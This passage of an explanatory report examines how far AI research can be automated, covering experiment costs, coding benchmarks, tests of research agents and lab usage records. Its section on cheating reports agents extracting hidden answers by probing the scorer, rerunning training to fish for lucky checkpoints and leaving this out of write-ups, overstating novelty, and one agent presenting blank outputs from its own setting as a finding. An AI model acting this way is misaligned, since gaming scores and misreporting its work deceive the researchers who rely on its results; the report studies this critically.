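Small experiments are cheap to repeat. Suppose a run takes five minutes on eight chips that each cost $2 an hour. One run would cost about $1.33, and all 126 runs of the comparison above would cost $168 and take ten and a half hours on one machine. At the same price per chip, a frontier training run that took 90 days on 100,000 chips would cost $432 million, about 324 million times as much as the small run. Repeating it 126 times in sequence would take 31 years.

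More chips would let a lab do many runs at once, but they don't remove the delay when each step depends on the last. AlphaEvolve needed 15 successive changes to reach one of its new methods for multiplying grids of numbers. Checking 15 changes in sequence takes 75 minutes if each check takes five minutes, but almost four years if each takes 90 days. Novikov and colleagues note that slow evaluations limit how many successive changes the system can make.

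Better models can make slower checks practical, because they need fewer attempts to find a good solution. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from a language model and needed a check that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so it can use around 100 hours of computing to check each candidate. This is far more than the few seconds in Wei's conditions, which suggests that speed matters less for search than he implies.

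Reinforcement learning needs many more attempts. If each of DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts had required the five-minute experiment, the experiments would have cost about $7 million at the same invented prices, which a frontier lab could easily afford. At 100 chip-hours each, they would have cost more than $1 billion, over twice the price of the frontier run. Labs can therefore train agents directly on the results of small experiments, but to train them on larger ones, they will need far fewer attempts or a cheaper substitute for the experiment.

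### Whether a small gain survives in a large model

Because labs rely on small experiments, the value of automatic feedback depends on whether results from small models predict results from large ones. This is hardly an issue for some work. AlphaEvolve's rule for splitting multiplications ran on the same kinds of chip and grid shape used to train Gemini. Its scheduling rule first worked in a simulator of Google's data centres, and measurements after its release confirmed the result.

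Changes to how a model learns are riskier. Suppose the error of a standard model falls by 10% each time its computing power grows tenfold. A new version has 3% less error in the smallest test, but its error falls by only 9% with each tenfold increase. Its advantage shrinks to 1.9% at ten times the computing power and 0.8% at a hundred times. At a thousand times, the new version is slightly worse than the standard model, and at a million times it is almost 4% worse. An agent that ran only the smallest test would measure the error accurately and still keep a change that makes large models worse.

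A researcher can detect this by testing several sizes and following the trend. But the largest tests, which are the most informative, also use the most computing power, and noise means they must be repeated. If results vary by 1% between runs, detecting the 0.8% advantage takes about 25 runs of each version, and each run uses a hundred times the computing power of the smallest test.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Some changes may help only in large models, and a search that drops every change that doesn't help in small ones will never find them. AlphaEvolve can test candidates at a small scale first and run larger tests only on the promising ones. This saves a lot of computing when small tests predict the larger results well, but otherwise it can discard the best ideas.

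Results from a smaller model can be misleading, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards shows. *DAPO* reports that a basic version of the method reached only 30% on AIME with a 32-billion-parameter model, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same starting model. Several fixes raised the score to 50%. The method also helped DeepSeek's much larger model, which reached 77.9%, but the data and training details differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A researcher who saw only the first 30% could easily have concluded that the method was mediocre, when the problem was partly the implementation and perhaps partly the size of the model.

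Wei notes that a search can safely tailor its answer to one problem when that problem is the only one anybody cares about, as when speeding up a program for a particular chip. But the automatic score for a training recipe comes from a tiny model, and the recipe is useful to a lab only if it also works for a larger model that the lab can afford to train only once.

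## Why coding became the strongest skill of language models

An AI research agent spends much of its time writing and running code, so the argument that AI R&D might be automated early depends partly on how well language models program. Programming is the skill they have learned best so far, and only mathematics comes close.

### From single functions to whole projects

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model trained further on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) tested it on 164 short problems, each asking for one function. Codex solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general model at the time, solved none.

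But programmers mostly change large programs that other people wrote, and rarely write isolated functions. SWE-bench, a test from 2023, measures how well models make such changes. Its tasks come from 12 open-source projects, whose code, bug reports and proposed changes are public. The full set has 2,294 tasks, as Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, and 850 of them come from Django, a toolkit for building websites.

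Each task starts from a bug report or request that the project's programmers have since dealt with. The model gets this text and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. A program then applies the change and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, while the other checks that everything else still works. The model never sees the tests, and its change has to pass all of them.

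Clark reports that the best score was about 2% in late 2023. By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9%. Over the same period, coding models turned into agents. With an early chatbot, a person had to paste the model's code into an editor to find out whether it worked. An agent can run the code itself and try again if it fails, so its first attempt no longer has to be right. Anthropic's engineers began to merge more code per day in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it.

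### What put coding ahead

Programmers have published enormous amounts of code for free, along with the history of its changes. When somebody fixes a bug in an open-source project, the record often includes the bug report, the fix and a test that shows the fix works. Few other jobs leave a similar record. Most contracts, for instance, are private, and the published ones don't show which clauses later caused disputes.

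There is good evidence that models learned from these records. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some SWE-bench tasks. But this doesn't show how much of the models' general skill came from public code.

Code also suits language models because it is text. Error messages and the commands that run a program are text too, so an agent can do almost all of the job in the format of its training data. An agent would need to work with drawings to do an architect's job, and to judge video to edit films. This explanation is plausible, but people infer it from how the models work, and its effect is hard to measure separately from other causes.

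Most software tests run in seconds, and labs can reward a model in training for passing them. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, took Kimi K3, an open model that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning for coding, and gave it more. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the resulting model, SWE-2, scored about 5 to 6 points higher than Kimi K3 on many coding benchmarks. This is a rough measure of what the extra training added, but it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on fast tests.

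An agent can also practise programming without hurting anybody. It usually works in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the code, so if it deletes everything, the lab can start a fresh copy. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that software, unlike military operations, is fairly easy to verify and, with enough backups, to reverse. That this difference contributed to the coding lead is again an inference. The difference also shrinks when an agent works on a live system, where a deleted customer record may be impossible to recover.

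Finally, coding agents found paying customers early. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, was working at thousands of companies by November 2025 and had merged hundreds of thousands of changes, according to the company's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025). Some customers are also expert testers. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes how Cognition's head of research tried nearly every Claude model inside Devin. Programmers' complaints are more useful than most because they can describe a fault precisely and often supply the code that triggers it. It is well documented that programmers pay for and test these models, but outsiders can't see how much their reports changed the training.

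### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench

In 2024 OpenAI had experts pick out 500 of the better SWE-bench tasks, a set called SWE-bench Verified. It became the standard test of coding, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because some of the answers had been in models' training data and many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

One task is to write a program that draws diagrams of code to show the type of each variable. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another case, GPT-5.2 guessed an unstated requirement because it remembered the release notes of a later version of the software.

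OpenAI audited 138 tasks from the coding test SWE-bench Verified that one of its older models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI considers these roughly 82 tasks, about 16% of the whole test, extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the test's tasks were flawed, though its page on the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

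If Mythos Preview's 93.9% refers to these 500 tasks, the model failed only about 30, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. It could have worked out some of the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, but it may have remembered others. The last ten or fifteen points on this test are therefore poor evidence of skill, but the rise from 2% to 75% is much stronger evidence, especially as models also do well on newer tests.

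OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

### Working code that a maintainer would reject

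Even perfect tests wouldn't fully show whether a code change is good. Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into an open-source project, also care whether other people will be able to understand and extend the code.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured how often project maintainers would reject AI-written changes that pass automated tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without being told which came from AI. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so some rejections reflect the reviewer's taste. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Their reasons included untidy style, damage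 to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the bug.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the code. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in 2025. The study is better evidence that test scores overstate how useful agents are than that agents can't write acceptable code.

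Cognition's FrontierCode tries to score what the maintainers were judging. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in which the agent must write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The result looks the same to a user. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer treats this as a reason to reject the model's change.

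Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for what they would accept. A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Any other change gets a score that depends on how many criteria it meets and how important they are. Some checks are ordinary tests, and for others a language model reads the code.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. It gives more weight to unstated requirements, such as following a project's conventions. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code, the agent should fix both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Because no attempt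 can score above 100%, at least 49.1% of Fable's attempts must have met every essential criterion.

Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how this test ranks models. But its own model, SWE-2, ranked third on FrontierCode 1.1 and sixth on 2.0 among the eight models that Cognition compares on both versions.

How capable a model looks depends heavily on the test. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro but 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. FrontierCode had stricter grading but also harder tasks, so the grading explains only part of the gap.

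### How far coding skill carries into AI research

A maintainer's standards, such as house style, matter less for some research code than for a product, because a researcher may run an experiment once and delete the script a week later. But a missed bug can do more harm in research code. If an agent removes copies of exam questions from one training file but overlooks copies in another, the program runs normally and reports a score that is too high, and other people may build on the false result.

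The work at a lab resembles benchmark tasks to very different degrees.

| Work | What is familiar from benchmarks | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up one operation on a chip | A small program with an exact timing | Very little |
| Coding a small experiment | A few files that run in minutes | A bug may give a wrong result without any error |
| Changing the main training program | Existing tests catch many faults | A huge codebase that many teams rely on |
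| Keeping a large cluster running | A crash is a clear signal | Practice copies would be very expensive |
| Finding out why a model got worse | Some experiments give scores | Nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like |

Benchmark fixes tend to be small, and the human-written ones in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. But size alone seems to be less of an obstacle than it was. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 had carried out a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. A migration often repeats a known kind of change in thousands of places, though, so it is probably easier than redesigning a program of that size.

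After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days, by Anthropic's estimate. This is one success that the company chose to publish. Claude could also check each guess immediately by seeing whether the jobs still crashed, which it couldn't have done if the upgrade had only made the models slightly worse.

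A more serious difference is that goals at work are often vague. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, it counted a task as broken if the description left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. That is fair in a test, but people at work make such requests all the time and sort out the details by talking. A benchmark that excludes vague tasks therefore leaves out part of what makes the real job hard.

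Agents seem to manage much longer tasks when their instructions are precise. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher writes that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person around 12 hours. On extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, agents already seemed able to do more than a hundred hours' worth of work. These rough figures suggest that researchers can delegate far more when they can say exactly what they want. Working out what to ask for is a large part of research, and the METR researcher thinks that automating AI R&D would also take a surprising amount of progress in judgement and creativity.

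Researchers at Berkeley took 48 published computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution and gave agents five hours to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 papers, Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 26 and GPT-6 Astra on 22, according to *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026). The four-paper gap between Gemini and Astra could easily be luck, but Astra is far ahead on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of mergeable code, by 42.8% to 26.3%. Being better at mergeable code evidently doesn't make a model better at research code by the same amount. However, the agents were working on problems that somebody else had chosen and already solved.

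### Whether coding was easy or labs chose it

Coding may lead because it suits language models, or because labs trained hardest for it. There is some direct evidence that training matters. Codex and GPT-3 were the same kind of model, so the gap between Codex's 28.8% and GPT-3's zero came mainly from the extra training on code. SWE-2's gains over Kimi K3 are further evidence. *METR Time Horizons* also suggests that labs focus disproportionately on coding, but gives no figures.

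The two explanations are hard to separate, because labs have good reason to put their effort where training works. Codex depended on code that programmers had already published. SWE-bench likewise used tests that the projects already had, though OpenAI later needed teams of engineers to find the bad ones.

FrontierCode shows roughly what good checks cost when free ones aren't enough. Its first version had 150 tasks, each taking more than 40 hours of expert work, for a total of over 6,000 hours. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, that work would cost over $900,000. Training a model may take many more tasks than testing one, and 10,000 tasks of this quality would cost over $60 million. A frontier lab could justify spending that much on accounting or law, but hardly on each of several hundred small occupations.

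If labs can buy good tasks and checks for other desk jobs in this way, models' skill at the largest and best-paid of those jobs could catch up with their coding soon after labs turn to them, and AI research would have only a short lead. If coding leads mainly because of things that money can't easily replace, such as decades of public records and the chance to practice without doing harm, most other jobs will lag for longer.

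The second possibility also limits how much coding skill can contribute to AI research. Labs can pay an experienced programmer to spend a week deciding on criteria for a good code change, then use them thousands of times. They can't do the same for choosing a research direction, because that choice takes months or years to check.

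## Tests of AI agents on research tasks

AI agents now often beat skilled researchers on research tasks that a computer can score, but they mostly fall short on tasks that people have to judge. Part of this gap comes from how easy the work is to check, but the tests also differ in how many attempts the agents get and how strong the human competition is.

### Making a training program faster

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

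Anthropic points out that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already tuned the code for frontier training runs, so the result doesn't mean that Claude could train Anthropic's next model 52 times as fast. AlphaEvolve's faster multiplication cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. The comparison with people is also loose, because someone given a week instead of a day would presumably achieve a speed-up of well over 4 times. The rise from 3 to 52 times is better evidence, since the task stayed the same.

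Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a public version of this kind of loop, called "autoresearch", in 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, and keeps the change if the error on unseen text falls. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) cites it as one piece of evidence that AI can improve a defined metric on its own.

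### Nine agents on an open problem

Making code faster rarely requires a new research idea. A more demanding test used a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model labels examples and a stronger model trains on those labels. The aim is for the strong model to end up much better than its teacher, despite the teacher's mistakes. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

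performance gap recovered = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours. They proposed methods, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum, and got a score for each method they submitted. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap, and the whole effort cost about $18,000.

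The comparison with the human researchers is weak. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. But a lab that wants the problem solved may not care how many hours the agents need if those hours are cheap.

Agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which Wen and colleagues describe as alien, trains the strong model on only half of the examples, favoring those whose labels match the labels of examples that the model represents similarly. This recovered 75% of the gap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that a large volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste.

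But people supplied some of the variety in those ideas. Each agent started with a different and deliberately vague direction, such as changing how much weight each example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little less than 69% of the gap, so a few vague sentences from people raised the result by roughly 30 points. More detailed guidance hurt performance. Agents given a fixed sequence of steps rushed into full experiments, while agents that planned their own work started with small tests of whether an idea made sense.

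The agents' best method also worked on two new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had recovered 78% on the original task and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by only 0.5 points, which could have been noise. They suspect their implementation was partly to blame, and they tried only one method. Still, labs ultimately want to improve production models, and the agents' work hasn't yet done that here.

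In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is better evidence than a contest with two people on one problem. But the models were again small, and each failure already had a measure the agents could use to test their methods.

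### A fixed score that didn't help much

Owen and Bye of Epoch AI got much weaker results on another task with a fixed score. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of training a language model after pre-training. They compared the results with a method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The method came from a recent paper that neither agent had seen.

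Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gains when training times were matched and the results excluded repeated runs that the task didn't allow. The figure was 35% with those runs included and no adjustment for the method's much slower training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it too, but stopped after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

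The human comparison was harsh on the agents here but lenient in the weak-to-strong project. A published method is an idea that worked, while many others failed, often without anybody writing them up. An ordinary research team with 3,000 hours of chip time might also have found nothing. So the 97% in the weak-to-strong project probably overstates the agents' lead over people, and the 15% here probably overstates how far behind they are. Owen and Bye also used only one paper. In the Berkeley test on 48 computer science papers, the best agent beat the published code on 28.

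The number of attempts may explain part of the difference between the two results. Each training run in the weak-to-strong project took less than two hours, so 800 hours were enough for at least 400 runs. If a fair trial of a new training method takes 100 hours of chip time, 3,000 hours are enough for only 30 trials.

### Agents that cheat

Agents can also raise a score without doing the research. In the weak-to-strong project, the agents couldn't see the correct answers to the test, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. They used this to extract answers:

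1. The agent estimated how sure it was of each prediction and picked the five it was least sure of.
2. It submitted all its predictions again with one of the five changed.
3. If the score rose, the new answer was right. If it fell, the old one was.

Each question had only two possible answers, so one extra submission could reveal the correct one. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. They hadn't predicted any of the agents' tricks, and after they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

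Another trick would have been good practice in ordinary engineering. On the coding task, the strong model was supposed to learn from the weak teacher whether pieces of code were correct, but agents wrote tests and ran the code instead. This was useless here because the researchers wanted a method for situations where nobody can run such tests. The score did not depend on whether the method would work in those situations.

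Both models in Owen and Bye's main test repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better result by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models also overstated how novel their methods were. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which is part of the work of using an agent.

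Some models cheat far more than others. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Two of these models come from Google, and one cheats almost eight times as often as the other, so a company can evidently build models that cheat much less. But even a low rate is a problem when a lab runs many agents and keeps the best result. If each run has a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one of 100 independent runs cheats is 55%. At 4.1%, it is about 98%. Cheating can produce higher scores than honest work, so the best-scoring run is more likely to have cheated than a run picked at random. Agents may cheat at different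 rates on research tasks than Gray Swan found, but keeping the best result would still favor runs that cheated.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers spend much of their day making small decisions that no program can score. To test how well Claude makes such decisions, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour before returning to a productive approach. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

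Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real.

The sample flatters the models because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Suppose that researchers go wrong at a share q of all moments, and that the 20% holds for Mythos Preview. Its suggestion would then be better than the researcher's in

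0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of cases. This is more than half only if researchers go wrong at over 68% of moments, which seems unlikely. The calculation is a little unfair to the model, since a suggestion as good as the researcher's strong choice may not have counted as better.

The judge also had hindsight about only one of the two options. The researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any problems with it had not appeared. A fairer test would carry out both steps and compare the results, though this would take much more work.

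Even on these figures, Mythos Preview could be a useful adviser, because it often suggests a better idea when a researcher is about to waste time. The researcher would still have to recognise when to take its advice.

### Judging research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgement at an earlier stage, when researchers decide which projects are worth starting. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs in which one of these researchers was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model gets a pair right if it picks the proposal that the researcher scored higher.

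On TASTE, Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Its score fell to 48% when it spent little effort on reasoning. No other model did clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best agents on general tests. In Sarah Wang's rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models isn't reliable.

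Some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question about safety research, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Better prompts or training might therefore close much of the gap with people.

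The human figure comes from comparing the labels with scores by researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. When Baig and colleagues counted only pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs. Both figures apply to unusually clear cases. Before the discussions, and with researchers at all levels of confidence included, agreement was 53%, barely better than chance.

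The test therefore measures whether a model agrees with experienced researchers, who often disagree with one another. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which produce useful results. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable used little text to reason and couldn't search the web. The timetable supports the first point, since the researchers had 90 minutes to read and 60 minutes to discuss 15 proposals. A senior researcher deciding how to spend a year would take much longer and might decide differently.

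Low agreement is evidence that this part of the job would be hard to automate. A lab can't easily train a model to have good taste when experienced researchers give contradictory labels for almost half of the pairs.

### Ordinary work at a research group

Epoch AI has tried to automate its own work, which includes planning research projects, drafting short articles and designing graphics. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 realistic tasks in the October round. Epoch graded the results against the standards it sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

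In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The program had run normally and produced numbers, so an automatic check that looked only for complete results files would have passed it, but a careful researcher would have wondered why so many answers were blank.

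The next month, Hong (2026) reported on six recent models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If agents judge their own research this way, they will often stop too early.

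No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October results, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing every task that AI can do guarantees that no model will pass any that remain. Average scores are more informative, though a model can still get a high average by meeting the easier criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye note that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

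### What the contrast shows about checking

Judging the same work with and without an automatic score shows the score's effect most clearly. METR (2025) did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real software tasks. The agent passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the work that METR reviewed by hand was good enough to use as it was. Agents have improved greatly since then, but the comparison is still useful because the agent and the tasks were the same, so the gap came from what the automatic tests left out.

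The other experiments don't isolate the effect as well. In the weak-to-strong project, agents got a score after each submission and could change course. In TASTE, a model read two proposals and gave an answer without trying either. The agents may therefore have done better mainly because they could try many ideas, and they may have been no better at judging ideas than the model in TASTE.

This kind of search is practical only when experiments need few resources, as they did in the weak-to-strong project. Owen and Bye's test is consistent with this, since its agents had a fixed score but far less opportunity to search.

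The results therefore suggest that agents do very well when each attempt takes few resources, the score is hard to cheat, and small improvements add up, but not that they can do every task a computer can check. A lab has plenty of work that meets these conditions, especially making programs faster. But it also has to choose which large experiments to run, and neither TASTE nor Anthropic's sample of next steps shows that agents can yet do this as well as its researchers.

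### From a short test to a research job

People can gain on AI agents when both have more time. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on the same research engineering tasks. The best agents scored much higher when both had two hours, but people made better use of extra time and were ahead when both had 32 hours in total. Those agents are now out of date, and the agents in the weak-to-strong project kept improving for days. Still, the reversal shows why a result from a short test may not hold for a project that takes months.

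People also do a lot of work before and after a test. Wen and colleagues chose the weak-to-strong problem, assembled the datasets, removed patterns that agents might exploit and wrote the scoring system. Afterwards they looked for cheating and tried a method on a larger model. The 800 hours don't include any of this work. Anthropic says the problem it picked was unusually well suited to automation because it had one objective measure of success. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in safety research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If so, agents could do most of the hours of work in a project while its value still depended on people.

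A test score can also leave out some of a lab's requirements. Wen and colleagues note that a new training method has to run efficiently on the lab's chips and work with its existing systems. An agent that optimises only for accuracy may produce a method that no other team can use.

A test usually ends when the agent submits its answer, but at a lab other people build on the result. If a researcher had believed Astra's finding about the missing answers, they might next have investigated a weakness that the models didn't have. An agent doing the whole job would have to discover such mistakes itself, perhaps weeks later, and work out which of its other conclusions depended on them.

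## What AI companies' own records show

Tests measure what AI agents can do on prepared tasks, while company records can show how much of a lab's everyday work agents already do. Anthropic published such figures in June 2026 and OpenAI in September, and METR spent eleven weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's unpublished data. Agents now write most of Anthropic's code, and at OpenAI they run for about three times as many hours as the researchers work. People at both companies still choose most of what the agents do.

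### Who writes the code at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure covers only lines that went into production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

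The amount of code each engineer merges per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high. Most of the rise came after late 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, noted in July 2026 that the figure was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it probably wouldn't have spent that long on them without Claude.

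A count of lines also doesn't measure quality. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by spring 2026, though they don't all agree. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it can be added to the codebase. Anthropic tested this on old code and found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. People still review code too, but Claude writes it faster than they can read it, so human review has become a bottleneck.

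Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code finishes a task without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session, so a mistake that neither the engineer nor the judge notices counts as a success. The engineers also choose which tasks to give Claude. The success rate would rise even without a better model if they have learned to do the tasks Claude tends to fail themselves, but would understate the improvement if they now give it harder tasks.

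### How long OpenAI's agents run

In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, their total running time had been below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the August figure equals 24.8 hours per human workday and includes agents that work in parallel or that other agents start. A researcher who keeps three agents running all day would come close to that figure, regardless of how much the agents accomplish.

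The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring output. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company also had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

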